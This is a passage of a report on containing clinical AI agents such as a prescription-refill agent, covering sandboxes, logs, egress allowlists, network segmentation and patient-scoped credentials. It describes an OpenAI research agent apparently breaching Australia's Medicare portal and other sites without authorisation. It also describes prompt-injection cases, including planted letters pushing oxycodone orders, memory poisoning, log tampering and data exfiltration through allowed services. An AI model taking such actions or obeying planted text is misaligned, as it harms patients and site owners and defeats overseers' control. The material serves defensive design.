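Many agents write memory files, which are notes on a user's preferences or on a procedure that worked, for use in later sessions. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a design in which the sandbox disappears at the end of each session, but the surrounding software first saves the agent's complete state in a folder on the host machine. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, lists five that keep no memory between tasks. Another, OpenCode, stores whole sessions in a database, including every message and tool output, so that a user can resume interrupted work. When an agent handles a refill, the tool outputs contain the patient's chart, so an agent built like OpenCode would keep every medication list it fetched, even if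 the clinic destroyed each sandbox on time.

Memory files can also carry a compromise from one patient to the next. Suppose the planted letter persuades the refill agent to note that this clinic adds a month of oxycodone to renewals. The next patient's chart contains no such letter, but the agent still loads the note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses this route in a test of agents that agree too readily with users. It runs a first chat and a follow-up as separate sessions and withholds the first transcript, so only saved files can carry a claim across. The agents in Maiti's fleet could change more than their memory files, because their framework lets an agent edit its own operating instructions, which the model then reads on every turn.

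Search indexes also hold copies of documents. An agent with many documents to search may index them in a vector database, which stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes research agents that create a separate vector database in every session for the documents they retrieve. If the refill agent did the same with the patient's letters, the clinic would have to delete the database as well as the sandbox. Deleting the index alone may not be enough if the files used to build it remain. *Raven* (2026), a system for running several agents together, can rebuild its index from its memory files.

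The model server keeps its own cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed, to avoid reprocessing that text at each step. This cache is on the machines that run the model, which often belong to another company, so destroying a container in the clinic doesn't clear it. How long the cache lasts depends on the provider.

Patient data can also remain in environments kept for reuse. To avoid slow starts, a cloud service may keep an idle environment running for a while, or save a snapshot and restore it at the next call. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) names Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs and Google's Agent Sandbox as services that use snapshots this way. A restored environment contains whatever was there before the pause, possibly including the last patient's lab results. Snapshots contain no patient data if the operator takes them before any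 arrives. Sivaraman and colleagues take theirs after loading software packages, then clone a container for each script and destroy it when the script ends. Virtual machines in the *Nanvix* design start fast enough that the operator can delete each one after use instead of making reuse safe.

Wang and Zheng's sandbox can isolate a program's file changes, show them to the user and discard them, but it can't undo anything the program has sent over the network. A renewal order reaches the EHR as a network message, so it will still be in the chart even if the clinic destroys the environment a second later. The order may be waiting for a signature or already on its way to the pharmacy, and someone will have to cancel it in the EHR.

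### Why the logs belong outside

The record of what the agent did should be kept after the environment is deleted. A log stored inside an ephemeral environment disappears with it, and the clinic then can't tell which charts a compromised agent opened or whom to notify. Losing the log after ten minutes would also defeat the purpose of HIPAA's requirement to record activity in systems with PHI.

An agent in a long-lived environment may also be able to change its logs. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, ran 16 kinds of attack against four open-source personal assistants, mostly in their recommended default configurations. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once. Log tampering worked on three of the four assistants. One of these, NemoClaw, runs the whole agent inside a sandbox but kept the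 logs where the agent could write to them.

The simplest remedy is to write the log at a point that all traffic must pass through and that the agent can't alter. Anthropic recommends a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards the agent's requests and can record them. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives each job its own Firecracker virtual machine and describes recording tool calls through a separate signing program that the agent can't reach, so that later changes to the record are detectable.

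Abdollahi and colleagues prepare for a stronger attacker, who takes over the logging system as well. They run the agent in one virtual machine and send all its file and network requests through a second one, which checks them against the user's policy. The second machine copies its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its entry is in the ledger, because nobody can undo a connection. File operations don't wait, so an attacker who captured the second machine could erase the log entries for the last few seconds of them. The design reduces network bandwidth, by half or more in a prototype on a small development board that imitates the required hardware. A prescription refill would hardly be affected because it moves little data.

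Even a log that nobody can alter may not be detailed enough. The ledger in *Airlock* records the destination of each connection, so it would show that the refill agent contacted the EHR at 10:42. The clinic would still need the EHR's access log, or a record of each tool call, to learn which patients' charts the agent opened. Detailed logs contain PHI, and Pirch and colleagues recommend choosing what to record and restricting who can read it.

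### An agent that runs no code

The original refill agent, without the potassium script, writes no programs and has no command line. It only calls tools that read the EHR and send orders to it, which is how many clinical agents are likely to work. Suppose the clinic runs this agent in a sandbox that nothing can escape, with a new microVM for each refill and nothing left behind afterward.

Running the agent in an isolated, short-lived environment doesn't change its access to patient records. The sandbox has to allow a connection to the EHR so the agent can process renewals, and the EHR checks the credential, not the machine that sent the request. In the hospital group from the blast radius example, the service account can still open 500,000 records. If each environment lasts ten minutes, one compromised session can read 600 records at 60 a minute. Forty-eight such sessions in a row, each reading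 the same planted text, can read 28,800 records, as many as a single eight-hour session. The limit on orders doesn't change either, since renewals leave the sandbox by the same permitted route as reads.

Pirch and colleagues found the same gap in real software. NemoClaw's sandbox blocked four of the five attacks on the machine around the agent, including attempts to steal stored credentials and overwrite the agent's code. But all four assistants, including NemoClaw, let an attacker use the agent's existing functions to extract another user's data and send messages to people the agent had no reason to contact. The assistants were general-purpose products and the results don't give a failure rate for clinical agents, but the same mechanism would apply to a refill agent with a broad login. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, whose guarantees exclude wrong outputs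 and "misuse of authorized remote services".

Isolation is still useful here, though less so. The software around the model processes files from outsiders, for instance to extract text from a scanned letter, and a flaw in that software could give an attacker access to the server. The sandbox would keep the attacker out of the clinic's other programs. An egress allowlist would also stop the agent from sending charts to an unknown address. Neither measure reduces the number of charts the agent can open through the EHR.

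Several sandboxes can contain an agent better than one if the clinic divides the agent's access among them. Wang and Zheng point out that the danger comes from combining private data, text from outsiders and a way to communicate, and that a single sandbox can't separate these when one legitimate step needs all of them. They propose splitting the task into stages with different permissions. For a refill, one stage could read the imported letters with no network connection or EHR credential, then pass a short list of findings to another stage that can draft the order but never sees the letters. The model that reads the planted request for oxycodone would then be unable to order anything.

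Each stage still passes the list of findings to the next, and Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a compromised stage can influence what it passes on. The list could therefore include a false statement that a specialist approved the lisinopril, in the same field that would hold a true one.

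## Limits on where the agent can connect

The refill agent's sandbox must allow connections to at least the EHR and the drug database. An egress allowlist specifies the only network destinations an agent may contact, and software outside the model enforces it.

### Where the list takes effect

To check whether lisinopril interacts with spironolactone, the agent's software starts with a name such as `api.drugdata.example`. It looks up the name's numeric address on a name server, connects to that address, sets up encryption and sends the query. The clinic can apply its list at several of these steps, and the step it chooses determines what the rules can refer to.

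A network policy filters connections by numeric address and port. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many servers, an administrator lists the addresses a container may contact, and the network software blocks connections to all others. But a container with no policy can connect anywhere, and a policy does nothing if the installed network software doesn't support policies. The administrator should therefore try a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before relying on the policy.

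Changing addresses are a bigger problem. The addresses of a database in a commercial cloud may change from day to day, and a name server's answer may be valid for only a minute. If the clinic lists today's addresses, the interaction check will fail when the provider moves the service. If the clinic allows a block of 65,536 of the cloud company's addresses, the agent can also reach every other customer's servers in that block, and an attacker can rent a server there.

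Filtering at name resolution avoids this, because the rule uses the name. The clinic's name server resolves the names of the EHR and the drug database and refuses all other lookups. It has to refuse them without forwarding them, since a lookup for a name in an attacker's domain can carry a few words of patient data in the name. But a program that already has a numeric address doesn't need a lookup. Some network software therefore combines the two methods by monitoring the name server's answers and opening the firewall only to those addresses, for as long as each answer is valid.

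If the clinic uses a proxy, that proxy is the sandbox's only route out. The agent's software requests a destination by name, and the proxy checks the name against the list of allowed destinations, looks up its current address and makes the connection. A simple proxy passes encrypted traffic through without reading it. A stricter one decrypts each request, so the clinic can allow drug interaction lookups but block uploads to the same service. Because the stricter proxy handles readable PHI, it is a target and needs its own protection.

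| Where the clinic applies the list | What a rule can refer to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Network policy | Numeric addresses and ports | Addresses change, and unrelated services may share one |
| Name resolution | Names | A program can connect to a numeric address directly |
| Proxy that passes encrypted traffic | Names | The proxy can't check what the agent sends |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | Names, types of request, contents | The proxy handles readable PHI |

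### When an approved destination carries data out

Suppose the clinic also lets the agent text patients when their renewals are ready, so the text-messaging service has to be on the allowlist. A misled agent can then text a patient's medication list to an attacker's phone, and the allowlist will not block it because the network destination is the same as for legitimate messages.

An attacker can also open an account with a service the agent is allowed to reach. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude, whose sandbox was allowed to connect to Anthropic's own programming interface. Claude contacted only that approved address, but a planted instruction led it to upload a user's data to the attacker's account there, where the attacker could collect it.

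For each entry on the list, the clinic should therefore ask whether an outsider could read what the agent sends there. The drug database is fairly safe because an attacker normally can't see other customers' lookups. Email, messaging, file sharing and public web forms are unsafe because an outsider could read what the agent sends through them. Services that fetch web pages on request are also unsafe, because approving that one address gives the agent access to much of the web.

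For the messaging service, the clinic can prevent the agent from choosing the recipient. The agent only requests a notice, and the clinic's software looks up the phone number in the chart, inserts the drug's name into a fixed sentence and sends the message from the clinic's account. A daily cap on the data the agent sends could also stop a bulk transfer without affecting refills, though it wouldn't stop the agent from leaking one chart. One 160-character summary for each of the hospital group's 500,000 patients comes to only about 80 megabytes, but a refill agent that sends 10 kilobytes per task and handles 40 refills a day would need 200 days to send that much.

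### Segmentation inside the hospital

Egress limits on internet traffic may leave connections within the hospital's own network unrestricted. The server that runs the refill agent may share that network with payroll, the imaging archive, the backup system and the infusion pumps. Network segmentation divides the network into zones and blocks connections between them unless a rule allows one. This limits what a machine can reach inside the hospital, no matter who controls it.

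In a hypothetical hospital with 400 servers on one undivided network, an attacker who takes over the agent's server can try to connect to the other 399. Some of them will probably have old software or a default password. If the hospital puts the agent's server in its own zone and allows it to connect only to the EHR's FHIR interface and the outgoing proxy, the attacker can try only those two. The attacker can't connect directly to the database behind the FHIR interface, so requests for patient data still have to pass the EHR's own access checks.

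The rules are harder to write than this example suggests. A laboratory analyser may send results through an old, undocumented server, and blocking that connection could delay a potassium result. Hospitals often have to record traffic for weeks before they can safely block any connection. Segmentation also leaves the permitted connections open. The EHR exchanges data with the laboratory, the pharmacy, billing and many other systems, so an attacker who takes over the EHR has a route to all of them.

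### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The website provides reports on medical and drug spending and is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. The case counts as overreach because the agent had an ordinary research task and no account of the incident mentions an attacker.

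OpenAI was running an experimental model that it didn't plan to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was supposed to use published statistics to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had difficulty finding the figure and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation.

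The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which is compatible because it was still 18 June in California.

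The agent read parts of internal program files, source code and settings on the portal, obtained a list of files and retrieved aggregate statistics. It also wrote files to the server, including a small test file it then read back. OpenAI said the model had not accessed individual patient or client records. Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or that the compromise extended further into the agency's network (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

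OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed any credentials, but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The later account is probably more accurate, since OpenAI was still investigating when it notified the agency. The difference matters to the agency because a working password may open another server and remains useful until somebody changes it, while a settings file only shows how one server works.

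Some security specialists doubted that the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) examined archived copies of the website and concluded that the site might already have been open to any visitor. A few days after the article appeared on 25 September, OpenAI stated that the model had found a way to gain "non-public access" and that this "should not have happened". This fuller statement makes it less likely that the agent only viewed public pages, although neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote.

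Martin also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that besides the portal, the same groups of agents probed a university's digital library and a US data website in May and June while doing ordinary data retrieval. OpenAI's review found that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at Victoria's health department. They retrieved its configuration and aggregate survey statistics, but no individual medical records.

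### Eighty-three days to a warning

OpenAI didn't notice the access when it happened. In July its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

OpenAI told Services Australia another 29 days later, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message in a routine check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email. Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time.

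In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for agents' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its handling of the matter. It said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

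OpenAI also blocked live internet access in its research environments and now gives agents stored copies of web pages. It added other network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, which it says would now detect similar activity and page staff for urgent review. The block is the stronger protection because it works even if the monitoring misses something. The Australian government plans to set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026).

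### Limits at both ends

An ordinary allowlist might not have prevented the incident, because the portal was a sensible place to look for drug spending and could well have been on a list of approved statistics sites. OpenAI's stored copies are more restrictive than an allowlist. They give the agent the published page without a connection to the server behind it, so the agent can't test or change anything there.

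Relying on stored copies makes some research harder. The Medicare portal produces reports on request, so the figure for skin medicines may not have existed on any page that OpenAI could have copied. Outbound limits are also harder to enforce when agents can use intermediaries. In Gibson's account, the agents at the Institute of Health and Welfare used outside browsing and download services to retrieve statistics. The material they downloaded appears to have been public, but a list of allowed destinations that includes such a service lets the agent choose the final destination.

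A refill agent needs the patient's latest potassium result, so it can't work from stored copies. But a refill requires only two or three services, so a clinic can list them and specify which requests the agent may make to each. That isn't possible for an agent whose job is to research anything on the web.

An organisation that receives connections from an agent can't rely on the sender's limits. Services Australia had no say in how OpenAI configured its research systems, and a hospital has no control over the agents that visit its public website. The receiving organisation has to assume that someone will eventually take over a machine that faces the internet. A statistics server should hold only the aggregate figures it publishes, have no route to the claims database and store no passwords that work elsewhere. If new figures have to come from that database, an internal system can send them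 to the statistics server, so the server never needs to open a connection to the internal network.

Separation of this kind may have protected Australian patients. But the agent was looking for a spending figure and had little reason to search for individual records, so the outcome doesn't show what a determined intruder could have reached from the same server.

### Change Healthcare and one stolen login

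An attack two years earlier on Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, shows what can happen when the intruder is determined, though no AI agent was involved. Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between US pharmacies, hospitals and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. When a pharmacist fills a prescription, a company like this transmits the claim and within seconds returns the amount the insurer will cover and the patient's share.

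Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, described the attack to Congress in May 2024. On 12 February, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a Change Healthcare remote-access portal. The portal didn't require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The intruders then moved through the company's systems and copied data. Nine days after the first login, they released ransomware, which encrypts files so the owner can't use them. The attack also locked Change Healthcare's backup systems, which slowed the recovery. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million.

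Pharmacies across the country could no longer send claims through Change Healthcare. Pharmacists couldn't tell what many insured patients owed, so some patients paid the full price and others went without their medicines. US military pharmacies around the world had to use manual procedures. UnitedHealth reported that electronic prescribing and pharmacy claims were working again on 7 March, about two weeks after the shutdown, while other services took much longer.

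The final count of people affected was about 192.7 million, more than half the US population. Change Healthcare reported that figure to the Department of Health and Human Services in July 2025. It had estimated 100 million in October 2024 and 190 million in January 2025.

The intruders got from one remote-access login to bulk patient data, live systems and backups, which is evidence that the company's internal systems were weakly separated. Nebraska's attorney general sued the company in December 2024, alleging that its systems were outdated and poorly segmented. The login also lacked a second proof of identity, which might have stopped the attack at the first step. Segmentation would have mattered once the intruders had logged in. For example, if the backups had been in a zone that the production systems couldn't alter, the company could have started restoring sooner.

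After discovering the ransomware, UnitedHealth cut Change Healthcare's connections to the outside, and Witty testified that the attack didn't spread to the rest of the group. But disconnecting everything at once also cut off the pharmacies. A company that has divided its network beforehand may be able to shut down one part and keep the others running.

A stolen agent token can give a thief similar initial access. With segmentation, the hospital can refuse the token when it comes from a machine outside the agent's zone, so the thief would also need to control a machine inside it.

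### The proposed segmentation rule

The current HIPAA Security Rule doesn't mention network segmentation, but an amendment that the Department of Health and Human Services proposed in January 2025 would explicitly require it. Health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle PHI for them would have to use technical controls to segment their electronic information systems in a "reasonable and appropriate" manner. They would also have to keep a map of how electronic PHI moves through their systems, update it at least once a year, and use multi-factor authentication with few exceptions. For a clinic with AI agents, the map might be as useful as the segmentation rule, because it could show administrators forgotten connections that they should close.

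The wording leaves the design to each organisation. A hospital might consider it reasonable to separate only the guest wireless network from everything else, which would not confine an agent's server. The EHR Association makes a similar complaint about the proposal's encryption and password standards, which refer to "authoritative sources" without naming any. It argues that undefined standards leave organisations to guess what compliance means and lead to uneven enforcement. A fixed design would also have drawbacks, because a village pharmacy with three computers and a hospital group with thousands of servers need different networks.

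The proposal is not yet in force. The earliest date for a final rule is July 2027, and the EHR Association wants a new proposal instead of a final version of this one. Reports of a new HIPAA rule in late 2026 refer to separate changes to the Privacy Rule, which GAO, the federal audit office, covers in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review dated 3 December. For now, a US hospital has to use the risk analysis required by the existing Security Rule to decide how far to segment its network.

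## Credentials limited by patient, action and time

The refill agent needs a connection to the EHR however the hospital divides its network, and the credential on each request determines what data the EHR returns. In the hospital group with 500,000 patients, a broad service account and a token for one patient use the same permitted connection. A scoped credential is an access token that is valid only for stated data and actions and for a limited time.

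EHR vendors already have a standard way to issue such tokens, called SMART on FHIR. It is a set of rules for connecting outside programs to an EHR, and it comes from HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR. SMART on FHIR builds on OAuth, a general standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password.

### How the refill agent gets a token

Ordinary software around the model can handle every step, so the model never needs to see the token.

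As a one-time first step, an administrator registers the agent with the EHR's authorization server, the component that issues tokens. The server stores an identifier for the agent, the web address where the agent may receive replies, and often a public key for checking that later requests come from the agent's software.

When the pharmacy's renewal request arrives, the doctor opens the patient's chart and starts the agent from it. The EHR passes the agent's software a launch code, which in HL7's *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide* looks like `launch=abc123`. The code ties the software's authorization request to the doctor's session and the open chart. An agent that starts outside the EHR has no open chart, so its software requests `launch/patient`, and someone has to select a patient.

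The software then sends the launch code to the authorization server with a list of scopes. Each scope is a short string that names a kind of data and the actions requested on it. The server checks the list, may prompt the doctor to approve it, and returns a one-time code that the software exchanges for the access token. A patient number comes with the token, and every scope that starts with `patient/` applies only to that patient. If a planted letter leads the model to request a different patient's chart, the EHR rejects the request.

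The server may grant more or less access than the agent requested. In HL7's example, a program that requests full access to one patient's allergies may receive read access only, or full access to the patient's entire chart. HL7 advises developers to check what the server granted, mainly so that their programs don't fail on a missing permission. For containment, excess access matters more, and a clinic can find it only by testing what its own server returns.

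The server also sets the token's lifetime. SMART recommends five minutes for programs that run without a user. A program that needs longer can request a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. The `online_access` scope allows this only while the doctor is logged in, while `offline_access` allows it to continue after the doctor logs out. A refill takes a few minutes and needs neither scope. Even if its access tokens last only five minutes, an agent with an offline refresh token may keep its access until somebody revokes it.

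### Reading a scope

The part of a scope before the slash determines whose data the program can reach. The next part names the type of FHIR resource, and the letters at the end stand for the permitted actions: create, read, update, delete and search.

| Scope | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | Read and search this patient's medication orders |
| `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` | Read and search this patient's allergies |
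| `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | Read and search this patient's lab results, but no other observations |
| `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | Create medication orders for this patient |
| `user/Observation.rs` | Read and search the observations of every patient whose data the doctor can open |
| `user/*.cruds` | Do anything to any record that the doctor could do |
| `system/*.rs` | Read and search everything the server allows this program, with no user involved |

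The refill agent needs the first four scopes, plus a similar one for blood pressure readings. The last scope is HL7's example of access for a bulk export.

The letters must appear in the order `cruds`, so a server may reject `.dus`. HL7 fixed the order because version 1 of SMART used whole words, and a server might otherwise misread `.read` as "read and delete". Many servers still accept the old words, but these are less specific. `.write` covers version 2's create, update and delete permissions, so an agent that requests `.write` to draft one renewal can also alter and delete existing orders.

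Even a correct scope often allows more than the task requires. HL7 notes that a program that only adds blood pressure readings needs `patient/Observation.c`, which also lets it add any other observation. A misled agent could use this scope to enter a false potassium result. An asterisk in place of `Observation` is wider still, because it covers every type of data the server has now and any it adds later, such as genetic results.

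HL7's guide gives mixed advice on broad access. It describes giving apps broad data sets as "consistent with current common practices", citing interface engines, which pass messages between hospital systems, as an example. It also encourages developers to request only what they need and not to use the asterisk for convenience. Yet its table of sample scopes lists `patient/*.cruds` for the goal "Read all available data about a patient". The narrower `patient/*.rs` would be enough, and a developer who copies the sample also requests the right to delete from the chart.

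Narrow scopes also take more work. Version 2 added the filters after the question mark, and HL7 still classes some of them as experimental, including filters that refer to a list of diagnosis codes. A list of narrow scopes can be too long to fit in a web request. If the agent needs another kind of data partway through a task, somebody has to approve the access. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who receive too many such requests start clicking "allow" without reading.

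Restricting access also creates a clinical risk. An EHR has its own permission settings beneath the scopes, and HL7 warns that a search may succeed while the server silently leaves out results the user or program is not allowed to see. An agent that searches for allergies could therefore receive an empty list for a patient who has an allergy. The clinic should give the agent full access to the few kinds of data that a safe renewal depends on, and limit its access to everything else.

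### One record, forty or half a million

In the blast radius formula, scopes reduce *N*, the number of records the agent can open, and expiry reduces *T*, the time it has to read them. The results below assume the same rate of 60 reads a minute.

| Credential | Records it opens | Time it works | Most records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account with bulk export | 500,000 | Until someone notices | 500,000 |
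| Service account without bulk export, one eight-hour session | 500,000 | 480 minutes | 28,800 |
| The same reach, but a token that expires and that the agent can't renew | 500,000 | 5 minutes | 300 |
| Token for a 40-patient worklist | 40 | 480 minutes | 40 |
| Token for one patient | 1 | 5 minutes | 1 |

Limiting a credential to one patient restricts chart access far more than shortening its lifetime to five minutes. It also works without anyone monitoring the agent, which matters because an agent can read all forty worklist charts in 40 seconds. Expiry has more effect on orders. A misled agent sending five renewals a minute can send 2,400 in eight hours but only 25 in five minutes.

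SMART has no scope for a worklist. Its `patient/` scopes cover one patient, and its `user/` scopes cover every patient whose records the doctor can access. To limit an agent to a worklist of 40 patients, the clinic has to configure the EHR's own permissions for that list or issue 40 one-patient tokens, one at a time. Separate tokens are safer because a letter planted in one chart can then expose only that chart, rather than all 40, provided the agent carries nothing harmful over to the next patient.

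The limit also depends on who picks the patient. If the agent can request a token for any patient number, it can collect 500,000 tokens, even though each opens only one record. The patient number should come from the clinic's queue of renewal requests, through software that the model doesn't control.

### An invitation that never expired

Expiry helps most when nobody remembers granting the access, as with the uninvited note-taker at the Ontario hospital. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes how the note-taker gained access.

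The departed physician had used his personal email address for the recurring meeting, against hospital policy. According to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the hospital deactivated his work email when he left in 2023, but his personal address stayed on the invitation list. In September 2024 he installed the transcription app Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to his calendar, which still held the invitation.

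The transcript included the seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital learned of the recording when the app emailed its summary to the participants. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, so fewer than 65 may have received it.

The meeting link worked like a token with no expiry date. Whoever held it could enter, and so could software that the holder installed more than a year later. An invitation list that lapsed every three months unless the organiser confirmed each name would have removed the physician in 2023. The commissioner's office recommended an audit of how the hospital ends departing staff's access, including calendar invitations. It also recommended a virtual lobby, where the host admits each participant by hand. The hospital had already blocked transcription tools on its own network, but that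 would not have stopped this one because its user was outside.

Ending the app's access did not recover the data. The hospital cancelled the app's invitation and told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not reply. The commissioner's office wrote that the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly.

### What scopes leave out

A scope describes data and actions, but not the reason for a request. `patient/Observation.rs` is the same string whether the agent is checking potassium for a prescription renewal or looking up results for a clerk who is curious about the patient. SMART has an optional launch field called `intent`, with values such as `reconcile-medications`, but the app uses it to choose which screen to open. HL7 doesn't standardise the values, and they don't restrict data access.

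The filters in version 2 also cannot restrict doses. They reuse FHIR's search terms, and the standard terms for medication orders include the drug and the order's status but not the dose, quantity or number of refills. A server that supported such filters for new orders could limit the agent to drafts of lisinopril, but could not use them to distinguish a draft for 10 mg a day from one for 100 mg.

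A scope also cannot contain a condition that depends on another part of the chart. Enforcing a rule such as "renew lisinopril only if the last potassium result was normal" requires a program that reads the result when the order is placed. The harmful renewal in the earlier example, for a patient whose potassium has become dangerously high, would satisfy every scope in the table.

Limiting what an agent can compile from separate permitted reads is harder still. Suppose the agent handles 40 refills in a day, each with a correct one-patient token, and follows a planted instruction to note every patient who takes an HIV drug. Each read is legitimate, but together they produce a list that no clinician requested. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limiting this kind of aggregation and enforcing permissions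 while the agent runs as the two main unsolved problems. They argue that software should authorise each tool call when it happens, taking into account whose authority the agent is using and for what task, rather than rely on a broad credential issued at the start.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests would close part of the gap by replacing the short string with a structured description, which could in principle include a maximum dose. NIST lists it among the standards that allow finer limits. EHR vendors would still have to agree on the fields and build the software that checks them.

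### Three ways to act for a doctor

The refill agent needs some of the doctor's authority. The clinic can grant it by sharing the doctor's login, forwarding the doctor's token or giving the agent its own identity.

| Design | What the agent can reach | What the log shows | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the doctor's login | Everything the doctor can | The doctor | Change the doctor's password and end open sessions |
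| It uses a token forwarded from the doctor's app | Whatever that token covers, until it expires | The doctor, through that app | Revoke the token, which also cuts off the app |
| It has its own identity and acts for the doctor | Only what both the doctor and the agent may do, within the token's scopes | The agent, acting for the doctor | Disable the agent's identity |

Sharing the login with the agent is the quickest option to set up and the worst for containment, because the agent can reach almost everything except orders that need an extra signing step, such as those for controlled drugs. NIST warns that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability, which it says matter particularly when health information is shared.

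Forwarding a token can be much safer, because the token may already be narrow. But an app that a doctor uses all day probably has a wide token, such as `user/*.cruds`, and the agent receives all of its access. The EHR also attributes the agent's requests to the app. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes a token work only with a secret key that stays with its rightful holder. This stops many thieves, but a clinic that forwards tokens would have to give the agent the key too.

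An agent with its own identity can do only what every applicable permission allows. For example, if the doctor may open every chart in the clinic, the clinic's policy restricts the agent to medication renewals, and the token names one patient, the agent can handle only that patient's renewals. An ordinary SMART launch supports this if the clinic registers the agent as a separate program, because the server then issues that program a token to act on the doctor's behalf. For the log to be useful, the EHR has to record both the agent's name and the doctor's.

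The drawback is more administration, because each agent is another account to set up, review and close. Some agents also run with no doctor present. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents acting on a person's request, which should stay within that person's permissions, from agents triggered by a schedule or an alarm. An agent that sorts the renewal queue overnight has no doctor's permissions to limit it. It would use `system/` scopes, and the clinic's policy for that program would be the main limit.

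Agents may also pass work to other agents. If the refill agent uses another agent for the interaction check, the second agent should get a token for the drug list only. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-built system, authority shrinks at each handover.

Surveys don't yet show which of the three designs hospitals use. The 35% of organisations in Imprivata's survey that run clinical agents under "delegated clinician identity" could be using any of them.

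### Keys the agent can use but not see

An agent that holds a token can leak it. Planted text may lead the model to copy the token into a message. NIST warns that developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs, and Maiti's account of a health company's fleet also includes keys exposed in these places. A credential proxy is a separate program that holds the secrets and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them.

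To check patient 4417's potassium, the model writes a call for the latest result. The agent's software sends the request to the proxy without a token. The proxy adds the token, forwards the request to the EHR and passes back the result. An attacker who controls the agent has no token to copy, and so can't use one to query the EHR later or from another computer.

While the session lasts, the attacker can still get the proxy to use the key. If the misled model requests the chart of patient 5120 and the proxy holds a service account's token, the proxy adds the token and the EHR returns the chart. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output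 file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

The refill agent is also a deputy, since it acts with the doctor's authority and may follow instructions in a stranger's letter. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the same problem, because the agent uses the user's authority to act on text that has none. Hiding the key from the agent does not address this problem.

To limit the misuse, the clinic can have the proxy obtain a token that covers only the patient whose refill it is handling. The renewal queue gives the proxy that patient's number when the refill starts. The proxy refuses any request that names someone else, and if it misses one, the EHR refuses it because the token doesn't cover that patient. A proxy with a broad token has no such backup, and its filter is easy to get wrong. For example, FHIR lets a program pack several requests into one batch. HL7's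 guide calls for checking each request, and a proxy that checks only the batch's outer address would let the requests inside through unchecked.

The proxy also gathers the clinic's secrets in one place. Anyone who takes it over can use every token it holds, so it belongs on a separate machine that the agent's code can't reach.

### Permission Tickets

A SMART launch gives access to one organisation's records. Suppose the patient has had blood tests at three hospitals and wants an agent to collect her potassium results. With SMART, she has to log in and approve the agent separately at each hospital. *Permission Ticket Architecture* (2026) proposes replacing these steps with one signed document. The paper comes from the Argonaut Project, a group of EHR vendors and health care organisations that develops and tests FHIR designs.

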